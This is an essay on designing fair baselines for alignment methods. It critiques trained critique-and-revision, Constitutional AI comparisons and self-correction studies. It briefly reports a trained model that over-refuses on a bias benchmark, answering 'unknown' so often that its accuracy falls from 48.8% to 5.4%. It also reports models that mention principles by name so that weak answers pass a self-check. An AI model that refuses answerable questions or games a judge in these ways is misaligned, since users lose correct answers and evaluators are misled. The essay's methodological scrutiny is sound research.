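# Fair baselines for alignment methods that use different inference procedures

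## What a baseline has to show

An alignment method is a way of getting a language model to behave as its developers or users intend, for instance by following instructions, keeping to a set of rules or refusing dangerous requests. Researchers compare a new method with a baseline, which is another method or model. They run both on the same test questions, have people or a program score the answers, and report the difference. That difference depends on the baseline as much as on the new method, so a weak baseline can make an ordinary method look good.

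*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) shows how much a baseline's prompt can affect a comparison. The paper describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. GPT-3 itself had learned only to continue text. Human labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which contains some examples of the task, labelers preferred the same InstructGPT model 71% of the time. That lead was still large enough to support the conclusion that training helped, but a few-shot prompt could eliminate the lead of a method with a smaller effect.

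### The methods and how researchers score them

Some alignment methods change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which showed how to do this without reinforcement learning.

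Other methods leave the weights unchanged and change the inference procedure, which is everything done to get an answer out of a trained model. The simplest change is to add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. A system prompt may contain a constitution, a list of plain-language principles that the answers should follow. Developers can also use a constitution in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rewrites its answers to fit the principles and then trains on the rewritten versions. A model also picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and those choices become preference data.

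The rewriting can also happen when the model is used. In critique and revision, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a new one. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this and compared them with system prompts, prompted revision and Constitutional AI.

A model can also use its extra calls to make fresh attempts. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) defines self-consistency as sampling several solutions and returning the most frequent answer. This works well for a sum, where two correct solutions end in the same number, but poorly for advice to a worried patient, since no two samples will match word for word. Best-of-N avoids the problem by sampling N answers and returning the one that a scorer rates highest. Lambert notes that researchers often use it as a baseline for preference training, although it does not change the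 model.

Alignment tasks seldom have an answer key, so researchers often rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or compares them in pairs. They then report a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers one method's answer. A win rate depends on the opponent. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 35.5% of comparisons against GPT-4o and 62.2% against GPT-4-0613, an older model. The ranking of two methods can also change with the opponent and the type of win rate. A model trained with preference optimization beat one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o, but lost to it on the unadjusted win rate against GPT-4-0613. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that win rates also depended on the prompt given to GPT-4, the judge.

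### A score and its inputs

It helps to write a measured score as a function:

S(weights, prompt, procedure, compute, tuning, scoring)

The weights are the trained model. The prompt is the text the model receives along with the user's question. Strictly, the prompt is part of the inference procedure, but we treat it separately here because so many comparisons differ in it. "Procedure" therefore means only the number of calls, the sampling, the revision and the selection. Compute is the amount of computation the method uses. Tuning is the effort put into choosing its settings. Scoring includes the test questions, the judge, the judge's instructions, the metric and, for a win rate, the opponent. A fault in the code can alter any of these unnoticed.

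Lambert writes that AI companies release their models' scores but not all the inputs that produced them, and he advises readers to treat models with slightly different announced scores as equal. He adds that controlling for the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) used to produce answers is important but not yet common practice.

A difference between two scores can be credited to one input only if the other inputs are equal, or if somebody has measured what they contribute. Suppose that a new method changes just the weights (W) and the procedure (R), with 0 for the old version of each and 1 for the new. Then

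S(W₁, R₁) − S(W₀, R₀) = [S(W₁, R₁) − S(W₀, R₁)] + [S(W₀, R₁) − S(W₀, R₀)]

The first bracket is what the new training adds when both models use the new procedure. The second is what the new procedure adds to the old model. S(W₀, R₁) cancels when the brackets are added, so the equation holds whatever its value. The total on the left, which is usually the headline number, therefore doesn't show how much comes from the training and how much from the procedure.

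Suppose a bank wants its assistant to obey twelve written rules. Its present system is an ordinary model with the rules in the system prompt, and a judge finds that 70% of its answers comply. A supplier offers a specially trained model that also criticises and revises each draft. It has the same rules in its prompt, and 82% of its answers comply. The bank can tell from these figures which system obeys the rules more often, but not whether the special training helped, because only the supplier's model revises its drafts. If the bank's old model did the same, it might reach 80%, in which case training adds 2 points, or only 71%, in which case training adds 11.

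Suppose the bank runs the test and gets 80%, then runs the supplier's model without revision and gets 74%. Training adds 4 points without revision but only 2 with it, because training and revision fix some of the same mistakes. The bank has now run every set of weights under every procedure, which is called a crossed design. The effect of training may depend on the procedure, so a report of that effect has to name the procedure used.

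Noise also makes small effects of this kind hard to detect. Lambert cites results from Olmo 3, an open language model, in which most evaluations had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points with the set-up held constant. With that much variation, a 2-point gain from a single run is hard to tell from luck.

Compute is hard to hold equal because changing the inference procedure nearly always changes the amount of compute used. Critique and revision, for example, takes more calls than a single answer. To equalise compute, an experimenter has to give the baseline a sensible use for the extra calls, such as drawing more samples.

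### Packages and components

The bank wants to know whether the complete system beats the one in use (a package question). The inputs may differ freely, because a buyer gets all of them together, but each package must be run as a competent user would run it, with its cost stated. The supplier's researchers want to know whether a named part, such as the training, causes the gain (a component question). To find out, they must hold everything else equal or measure it separately.

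Both questions are reasonable. The mistake is to compare whole packages and then draw a conclusion about one component. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists failure to identify the sources of a gain among four bad habits in the field. Its main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements credited to new neural network designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

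The usual remedy is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure how much performance drops. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations but caution that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that they can take too many resources to be practical. Another reason for care is that the drops from removing each part separately may not add up to the drop from removing both. In the bank's case, removing only the training lowers the score by 2 points and removing only the revision lowers it by 8, but removing both lowers it by 12 rather than 10.

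A comparison of one component can also keep the others the same. *ThinkTwice* (2026) compared several ways of revising an answer and used the same revision instruction in all of them, so that better wording could not favour one procedure. It also limited the number of retries so that the revising procedures used similar amounts of compute. Answering without revision still used less, so a gain over that baseline combines the benefits of revision and extra compute.

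A fair package comparison also needs a baseline that was optimized with comparable effort. In *REFORMS*, a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to justify their baselines and report how they trained and optimized them. If the new model is the best of many candidates and the baseline is the first one that ran, the baseline is weak and the new model's advantage may be illusory. The checklist was written for scientists who apply machine learning, but the point also holds for people who invent methods.

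### Three questions about self-correction

The most careful account of which baseline each claim needs comes from work on self-correction, which covers any procedure in which a language model refines its answers at inference time. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many researchers asked only whether models "can self-correct". The survey splits this into three questions.

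| Question | What the first answer needs | What the final answer has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best possible first answer unaided? | A strong prompt, and the same model and information as the revision | The first answer |
| Can it do so with outside information? | A strong prompt, and the outside information wherever that can help | The first answer |
| Is the final output better than that of other methods? | Nothing in particular | Strong alternatives at comparable cost |

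The first two are component questions about correction itself, and the last is a package question. Both component questions depend on what "best possible" means. Kamoi and colleagues define it as an answer produced with best effort, using any information available to the correcting step, including tools, documents and fine-tuning. Nobody can prove that a better prompt does not exist, so this standard cannot be met literally. In practice, it means giving the baseline the same information as the correcting step and making an honest attempt to get a good answer from it.

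These requirements lead to a classification of experiments. A framework is unrealistic if it uses oracle information, which would not be available in real use, such as the correct answer. For example, if an experimenter checks the answer key and lets the model revise only its wrong answers, revision cannot spoil a right one. Kamoi and colleagues hold that such a framework cannot settle any of the three questions.

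A realistic framework is fair if it starts from the best possible first answer and unfair otherwise. A system that consults a search engine only when it checks its draft is unfair, because it could have searched before drafting. A system that runs its draft program through a code interpreter is fair, because there is no easy way to use the interpreter before the program exists. An experiment on the late-search system can still show whether its final answers are better than its rivals', but not whether revision improves on a good first attempt. Similarly, experiments in which one model corrects another can test the quality of the final output, but not whether a model can improve its own work.

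The bank's old model scored 70% with the rules in the prompt and 80% after revising, with no new information. If the prompt was good, this is evidence that the model can improve its answers unaided. It doesn't settle the question about final output, because the same model might also reach 80% or more by drawing three answers and picking the best, using no more compute. Many published gains have this form. The main table of *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a later benchmark, lists how far each correction method moves the score from the base answer. That is the right format for the questions about improvement, but it provides little evidence about how correction compares with other uses of the same compute.

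Kamoi and colleagues turned the scheme into a checklist. Every study has to state its question and type of framework, avoid oracle information and, if it uses fine-tuning, report the amount of annotation and computation. Claims of improvement require strong prompts for the first answer. If the correcting step has tools or special training, the model that writes the first answer should get them too, as far as possible. Claims about final output require strong baselines that use a comparable amount of computation, such as self-consistency and generate-and-rank, a family that includes best-of-N. They also recommend measuring the quality of the criticism directly, for example by how often it detects a real error. A separate list for negative results requires a strong prompt for the correcting step, because a weak one would bias the comparison against correction.

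Most of the evidence for this scheme comes from mathematics, code and factual questions. The same logic applies to alignment with two adjustments, the first of which concerns oracles. Without an answer key, no correct answer can leak, but a similar problem arises if the judge that grades the final answers also chooses among the drafts. This setup is realistic, since the bank could run such a judge in daily use, but part of the measured gain may be agreement with the judge's errors.

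When a model reasons before it replies, the experiment also has to specify what counts as the first answer and whether the baseline may reason for as long as the method under test. The survey covers work up to May 2024, but its closing pages point to one such model, OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to recognise its mistakes and refine its thinking. Models of this kind are now common, and they may draft and revise several times before the user sees any output.

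## A worked case: trained critique and revision against system prompts and Constitutional AI

Most of the problems in the bank example also arise in a real paper, published by Bell and colleagues in November 2026. The paper presents Reflect-Reasoning, which trains a model to draft an answer, check the draft against a constitution in its prompt and rewrite it where needed. The constitution may be one the model was not trained on, so a single trained model could serve a clinic and a brokerage with different rules. The appendix gives enough detail to work out which differences between Reflect-Reasoning and its baselines could have produced the gains.

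### The two phases of training

The team started from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It gathered 125 training principles, many of them broad, such as being truthful, courteous or clear about uncertainty.

In the first phase, the original model receives a question with 8 to 15 of these principles and writes an answer. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, notes which principles the answer could serve better and decides whether to keep or revise it. If it revises, it also writes the critique and the new answer. The team joined these pieces into one text, selected the texts so that two-thirds contained a revision, and used SFT to teach the model to write the whole text itself. The model therefore learns from its own drafts, but the verdicts, critiques and rewritten answers it imitates come from GPT-4.1.

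The second phase is reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes four full responses, a GPT model judges them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score of a response is

R = 0.2 × (format + draft + revision + both + rank) + 0.1 × length

"Format" rewards the expected structure. "Draft" is +1 if the draft beats the original model's answer, 0 if it ties and −1 if it loses. "Revision" scores the rewritten answer against the model's own draft in the same way, except that a loss is usually −0.3. "Both" adds 2 if the draft and the revision each win. "Rank" runs from +1 for the best of the four responses to −1 for the worst. "Length" penalizes responses longer than 512 tokens.

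This scoring favours revising. A model that keeps its draft gets 0 for revision, so rewriting raises the average score if the new version wins more than three times for every ten losses, even without the bonus for winning both comparisons. After training, the four models for which Bell and colleagues list revision rates rewrote between 91% and 100% of their drafts.

### What each baseline received

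| System | Weights | Constitution in prompt | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-Reasoning | Trained in both phases | Yes | Draft, critique and revision in one generation |
| System prompt | Original | Yes | One direct answer |
| Prompted revision | Original | Yes | Draft, decision, then critique and revision, in separate calls |
| Constitutional AI | Trained by Constitutional AI | Yes in one version, no in the other | One direct answer |

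The system-prompt baseline gives the original model the list of principles and an instruction to conform to all of them. In prompted revision, the same model also decides whether its draft needs work and, if so, criticises and rewrites it without help from GPT-4.1.

Prompted revision comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced it in January as a method in its own right. In the November version, the model makes a single decision to keep or revise its draft instead of scoring it on every principle, and the critique prompt no longer includes a worked example. Nobody has measured whether either change weakened the baseline.

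*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a different purpose. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The assistant criticised and rewrote each answer several times, each time using one principle drawn at random from a list of about ten. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites. In a second stage, an AI judge chose between pairs of answers, and its choices were used to train a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The finished assistant answers without a critique step, and the principles are in its weights rather than its prompt.

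The 2022 paper also had a baseline problem, because its baselines were evaluated by a different standard from the one they were trained on. They were trained on ratings from crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. For the evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues say this instruction is why the baseline trained for harmlessness did not score further above the one trained only to be helpful.

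Bell and colleagues trained a Constitutional AI version of one model, Olmo-3-7B. They used a single round of critique and revision, then SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO) in place of the preference model and reinforcement learning. They do not state which principles they trained it on or which model chose between its answers. This is a serious gap, because the baseline was trained on rules much like those in the test if they used the 125 training principles, but on almost none if they used a short list about harm.

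The group had built such models before. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B on constitutions of ten principles, applying one random principle at a time, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and DPO as the last step. They may have used the same method in November, but the later paper does not confirm it.

### The win rates and what they cost

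Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers conformed better to the constitution, with ties counting as half a win. Bell and colleagues report that, on 16 principles not used in training, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against the system prompt and 66.8% to 86.9% against prompted revision.

The team also tested the models on published codes of ethics for finance and medicine. Win rates against prompted revision ranged from 57.2% to 80.2% in finance and from 59.9% to 86.3% in medicine. The weakest result was Mistral's 51.5% against the system prompt in finance, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

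Results on legal ethics were much worse. With a list of 12 legal principles, the trained Qwen model won only 15.8% of comparisons with the system prompt and 12.0% with prompted revision. With the full list of 53 principles, it won close to half of both. Bell and colleagues moved these results to the appendix because the difference between the two lists made them doubt the judge, and because human raters preferred Reflect-Reasoning in both legal comparisons. Their doubt is reasonable, but the same judge also produced all the favourable results.

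A second measure is how often an answer breaks a principle outright. On the held-out principles, training lowered the violation rate by 2.65 to 5.36 percentage points relative to prompted revision for four of the five models. Qwen, the exception, won 82.2% of its comparisons with prompted revision, but its violation rate was no lower. Its wins probably came mostly from pairs in which both answers were acceptable and one was more thorough.

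The next table gives the average number of tokens per question.

| System | Input | Output | Total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 724 | 238 | 961 | 238 |
| Reflect-Reasoning | 724 | 1,424 | 2,148 | 568 |
| Prompted revision | 2,682 | 805 | 3,487 | 284 |

Bell and colleagues emphasise that Reflect-Reasoning uses about 60% as many total tokens as prompted revision. All of the saving is in input tokens, because prompted revision processes the constitution again at every call. Reflect-Reasoning generates almost 1.8 times as many output tokens, which take more computation than input tokens. If an output token takes more than about 3.2 times as much computation as an input token, Reflect-Reasoning takes more computation overall, which Bell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote can happen. The trained model also generates six times as many tokens per question as the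 model with the system prompt.

### Revising better or revising more often

The trained models revised nearly all their drafts, but the prompted baseline often kept its draft. The baseline revised 98.7% of the time with Mistral, 62.8% with Tulu, 46.5% with Olmo-3-7B and 21.0% with Qwen. Part of the gain could therefore come from revising more often, which requires no training. To test this, Bell and colleagues compared the systems only on prompts where both revised.

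| Model | All prompts | Both revise | Number of prompts where both revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 271 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | 70 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 158 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 469 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 289 |

The remaining lead is small enough to be due to chance for both Olmo models, but it barely changes for Mistral and Tulu. Mistral is the most informative case because its baseline revised almost every draft, and the trained version still won about three-quarters of the time. Training seems to improve the revisions of some models, but for others much of the headline figure comes from how often the baseline revised.

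One weakness of the control is that it keeps only the prompts on which the original model found fault with its own draft, and these may differ from the rest in difficulty. For Tulu, it leaves out the 201 prompts on which at least one system kept its draft, and the trained model won 93% of those.

A more direct test would skip the decision step and make the baseline revise every time. Bell and colleagues don't report such a run, so how well prompted revision works when it is always applied remains unknown for every model except Mistral.

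### Longer answers

Final answers from the trained models were about twice as long as those from prompted revision, ranging from 41% longer for Mistral to 163% longer for Qwen. The judge's instructions forbid rewarding length for its own sake, but a longer answer has more room to satisfy a long list of principles. Several of the held-out principles, such as citing sources, pointing users to other sources and stating uncertainty, practically require more text.

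Bell and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on pairs where both systems revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the baseline's. Tulu still won 75.8% and Mistral 73.1%. Olmo-3-7B won 45.2% (95% interval 33.1% to 57.3%), which shows no sign of an advantage. The two larger models produced only about ten such pairs each, too few to analyse. In the main text, Bell and colleagues describe win rates as largely stable under the length filter, which is fair only for Tulu and Mistral.

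Bell and colleagues did not run this length control against the system prompt, although the length difference is even larger there (568 tokens against 238). The paper's highest win rates therefore have no length control. The section "Scoring answers that differ in length and form" discusses how much a judge's preference for length can distort a comparison.

### GPT-4.1's share of the gain

A larger model wrote most of the first-phase training text, and a GPT model judged the second phase, so the gain might come from copying a stronger teacher rather than from learning to reflect. Bell and colleagues examined this with two variants of Tulu. One stopped after the SFT phase, and the other went through both phases with the original Tulu replacing the GPT model as judge.

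| Version of Tulu | Against system prompt | Against prompted revision |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Both phases, judged by Tulu itself | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Both phases, judged by a GPT model | 94.7% | 86.9% |

The three versions beat prompted revision at odds of 1.8 to 1, 3.9 to 1 and 6.6 to 1. The second phase clearly improves on imitation alone, even with a weak judge, and a stronger judge improves the results further.

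Bell and colleagues call the middle version self-supervised, but it started from weights already trained on GPT-4.1's critiques. The experiment shows that the second phase can work without a strong judge, but not that the whole method can work without a strong teacher. Testing that would require a version in which Tulu writes its own first-phase critiques, which the paper does not include.

### The judge and the human raters

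GPT models guided the training, so the team chose a judge from a different company for the evaluation. This prevents the trained model from scoring well merely by matching biases specific to the GPT models, but it doesn't remove biases that those models share with the new judge.

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to compare five pairs of answers each. Across the held-out, medical and financial tests, the majority of raters preferred Reflect-Reasoning in 85.3% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%. The judge agreed with the human majority in 73.0% to 78.9% of cases, depending on the test.

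These averages combine an easy comparison with a hard one. When the baseline was the system prompt, the judge matched the human majority in 89.5% to 100% of cases. When the baseline was prompted revision, it matched in only 60.7% of cases on the held-out principles, 55.6% in medicine and 46.7% in finance. The raters also disagreed more with each other on these pairs, so judge error does not explain all of the drop. Each test had only 15 to 28 items.

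The human majority still favoured Reflect-Reasoning over prompted revision, in 76.8% of held-out cases, 75.0% of medical cases and 66.7% of financial cases. On the same items, the judge favoured it in 83.9%, 91.7% and 83.3% of cases. People therefore preferred the same method as the judge, but by a smaller margin.

The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the answers that people rated. The appendix names Olmo-3-7B, while the caption to the human results names Tulu. The judge's win rates on the rated items are close to Tulu's overall results and well above Olmo's, so the caption is probably right. If so, the human study covers the model with the strongest results and provides little evidence about Olmo, whose lead shrank most under the controls for revision and length.

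The judge and the raters assessed only conformity to the principles. They did not assess accuracy, which fell sharply on one safety test. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, asks questions about people in short scenarios, some of which contain enough information to settle the answer. With a constitution against stereotyping, the original model answered 48.8% of these questions correctly. The trained model answered only 5.4% correctly, because it usually replied that the answer was unknown. A bank might well consider such an assistant worse, even if it scored higher on conformity.

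### Constitutional AI with and without the constitution

The Constitutional AI comparison was run twice, which shows what the prompt contributes. The table below shows how often the trained Olmo-3-7B beat each opponent, so a lower figure means a stronger opponent.

| Opponent (all Olmo-3-7B) | Held-out principles | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | at least 82.5% | 70.2% | 84.2% |
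| Prompted revision | 66.8% | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Constitutional AI, constitution in prompt | 77.1% | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| Constitutional AI, no constitution in prompt | 76.8% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In finance, Reflect-Reasoning's win rate falls from 78.8% to 59.0% when the baseline's prompt includes the constitution. The weights and procedure are the same in both comparisons, so the difference of about 20 points comes from telling the baseline which rules to follow. A paper that reported only the comparison without the constitution would have attributed that difference to the new method.

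The effect is small in medicine and absent on the held-out principles, possibly because an ordinary assistant is friendly and avoids discriminatory language without being asked, but is unlikely to follow the disclosure rules for investment analysts unless told to. The unknown training principles could also matter.

Constitutional AI with the constitution in its prompt also appears to be the strongest baseline in finance. It answers directly in about 150 tokens, while prompted revision uses nearly 550. Win rates against a shared opponent rank two baselines only indirectly, and the corresponding gap in medicine is within the noise. Even so, a trained model with a good prompt may be a harder baseline than an untrained one that revises. Nobody combined the two by having the Constitutional AI model revise its own answers.

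### What remained unmatched

Bell and colleagues describe their method as teaching a model how to reason about principles, rather than which principles to follow. The most useful missing baseline for testing that claim would use the same questions, the same changing constitutions and the same judge, but train the model to give a good answer at once, with no critique. If such a model did as well as Reflect-Reasoning, the benefit would come from practice with many constitutions, and the reflection would add computation without improving the results. The Constitutional AI baseline cannot replace this comparison because its training differs from Reflect-Reasoning's in many other ways.

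The trained models' output already contains some of the evidence needed. Every response includes a draft, and the second phase explicitly rewards drafts that beat the original model's answer. Comparing those drafts with the system-prompt baseline would show how much training improved the first attempt, but Bell and colleagues report only comparisons of final answers.

The baselines also had no access to GPT-4.1. Kamoi and colleagues' checklist says that experimenters should extend any special training to the model that writes the first answer, as far as possible. The team could have fine-tuned the original model on GPT-4.1's rewritten answers alone, or put a few of GPT-4.1's critiques into the revision prompt as examples. Either baseline would help separate the effect of GPT-4.1 from the effect of the procedure.

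Some of the systems also had the advantage of extra computation. The original model could write six direct answers with the output tokens of one Reflect-Reasoning response and keep the best, though choosing among them would take some additional computation. The paper includes neither a best-of-N baseline of this kind nor one that reasons about the principles before it answers.

Finally, the team adapted the new method to individual models. It allowed longer responses when training Olmo and Mistral, and for Mistral it also removed the penalty for failed revisions. It reports no comparable adjustment of the baselines' prompts.

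Few of these gaps matter much to a company choosing between Reflect-Reasoning and a plain system prompt. The trained package usually conforms better, except on the legal test, but it produces six times as much output. The gaps matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether learned reflection causes the better conformance.

### The January paper and an unprompted baseline

When Bell and colleagues introduced prompted revision in January, they gave the baseline the constitution in their main experiment. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral-7B on two constitutions full of deliberately unusual rules, such as including a postcolonial critique or considering the next seven generations. GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. Revision helped all three models. The gain was largest for Claude on the first constitution, from 2.895 to 4.155, where the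 direct answers had scored lowest. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose only from 4.554 to 4.652, although the share of ratings counted as violations fell from 7.7% to 3.5%.

The paper also compares the procedure's cost with that of Self-Refine, an older method that alternates feedback and rewriting. The original Self-Refine prompts steered the model towards general helpfulness instead of the constitution, so Bell and colleagues rewrote them and supplied new examples. This is good practice because a baseline designed for another task can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. The results for GPT-4.1-mini on the first constitution are below.

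| Procedure | Tokens per question | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with constitution | 742 | 7.7% |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, all cycles | 20,744 | 1.4% |

Bell and colleagues describe the violation rates as comparable and conclude that Reflect uses fewer tokens. Reflect does use about half as many tokens as one cycle of Self-Refine, but it has about twice as many violations. Reflect can repeat its cycle, so running it for two cycles would have compared the methods at closer to equal token use. On a second constitution, whose only principles were honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, the direct answers already had almost no violations. Reflect used far fewer tokens than Self-Refine on that constitution and did no worse.

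A later experiment in the same paper used a much weaker baseline. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on Reflect's output, once with SFT on 1,664 revised answers and once with DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions. They then tested the models without a constitution in the prompt. The original model scored 1.68, the DPO model 1.70 and the SFT model 4.60.

The rise from 1.68 to 4.60 is large partly because the original model was not instructed to mention seven generations or Japanese ideas about silence. In the main experiment, the same model scored 4.554 with the same constitution in its prompt, so fine-tuning gained about 0.05 points over prompting. The two scores may not come from the same questions, however. The main experiment used 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, while for the fine-tuning experiment Bell and colleagues name the constitution but not the test prompts.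 Different questions could shift the 0.05 in either direction, but they are unlikely to account for the gap of almost three points between the two baselines.

The stated reason for leaving out the constitution is to reproduce a realistic deployment. That makes sense if the aim is to build the rules into the weights and avoid a long prompt on every call, which the SFT model achieves. But a company that wants its rules followed would put them in the prompt until it had such a model, so the prompted score is the better baseline for measuring how much conformity the company would gain by switching.

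The DPO score of 1.70 is also weak evidence about preference optimization in general. The model had written both the drafts and the revisions with the constitution in its context, so the two answers in a pair may have differed too little to teach the rules themselves. And the team used a learning-rate multiplier for DPO that was one-twentieth of the one for SFT.

Bell and colleagues add that the fine-tuned models could do worse than an ordinary model inside the Reflect procedure, though they give no figures. They suggest that the models had learned to mention the principles by name, so weak answers looked compliant and passed the self-check without revision. GPT-4.1, the judge, probably had a similar weakness, since the paper's limitations section says it likely favoured answers that list each principle. The fine-tuned models' failure led the group to propose training models specifically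 for critique and revision, an idea that became Reflect-Reasoning ten months later.

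## Matching the information in the prompt

In Bell and colleagues' finance test, Reflect-Reasoning's win rate fell by about 20 points once the Constitutional AI baseline had the constitution in its prompt. A similar difference can occur within a single revision method, which uses at least one prompt for the draft and another for the feedback. If the feedback prompt includes a requirement that the draft prompt left out, the answer may improve because the model now has the whole task. A comparison is prompt-matched if every method is given the same information about the task, and so is the model when it writes the first draft that a revision is compared with.

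### A requirement that appears only in the feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in the Self-Refine paper by Madaan and colleagues. One of its tests, CommonGen-Hard, requires a model to write coherent text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is based on how many appear. The original prompt for the first answer did not clearly state that every concept had to be included.

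Suppose the list has 25 concepts and the model writes a pleasant passage that uses 13. In the feedback step, the model lists the other 12 as missing. In the next step, it adds most of them, and the score jumps. The draft was a sensible response to the prompt the model had, so the model has not corrected a mistake in its reasoning.

Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding one instruction to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts".

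| Prompt for the first answer | Who ran it | One call | After revision (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Madaan and colleagues | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original | Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Requirement stated | Huang and colleagues | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Huang and colleagues tested a vague first prompt and a complete one, each with and without revision. Revision raised the score by 8.1 points after the vague prompt but lowered it by 6.7 after the complete one. Without revision, stating the requirement in the first prompt raised the score by 28.8 points, and this single call scored higher than seven calls that began with the vague prompt.

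The experiment has limits. Huang and colleagues kept the old feedback prompt, and a better one might have improved the stronger drafts. The new instruction also mentions a paragraph, which may have led to longer text with room for more concepts. They don't explain why the published gain of 23 points shrank to 8.1 in the rerun, though a different model version could be responsible. But none of these limits restores the original conclusion, because adding one line to the first prompt produced most of the apparent benefit of revision.

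Alignment researchers can easily make the same mistake, because their requirements are often plain-language rules. If the bank put its twelve rules only in the critique prompt, revision would look very effective, even though putting the rules in the system prompt might achieve as much in one call. Huang and colleagues advise researchers to put the complete task description in the first prompt and to spend as much effort on that prompt as on the revision prompts.

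### Information from the answer key

A revision method can also gain from oracle information, such as the answer key. Some early self-correction experiments used the key to decide when to stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with and without this rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

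| Procedure | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Up to two rounds, stopped by the answer key | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| One round, no key | 75.1% | 38.1% |
| Two rounds, no key | 74.7% | 41.8% |

The reason is simple arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (share of answers that go from wrong to right) − (share that go from right to wrong)

The stopping rule sets the last term to zero, so the measured change can't be negative. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that when Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, it fixed 12.75% of them and spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy fell by half a point. If an answer key had stopped it from revising correct answers, its accuracy would have risen by 12.75 points.

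Even random guessing would raise accuracy under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so picking at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by "correcting" itself.

Oracle information is still useful for finding an upper limit. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses it this way with small language models, on the reasoning that a model that can't improve with oracle access won't improve without it.

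On tasks without an answer key, a grader's checklist can leak information in a similar way. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays and mathematics. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The table shows pass rates for two models after four rounds of revision.

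| What the model received when revising | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| (First answer, before revision) | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| No new information | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The items it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the checklist results that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs revision. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the models wrote their first answers without being given the criteria. Putting the checklist in the first prompt would help separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include that condition. Lee and colleagues also generated most checklists from reference answers, so some items may give away part of the solution.

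Telling the model which items it failed leaks still more information, because GPT-4.1 both identifies the failures and grades the revision. Lee and colleagues present this as a simulation of a user who points out what is wrong, which is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can correct itself.

### The dispute over fair revision prompts

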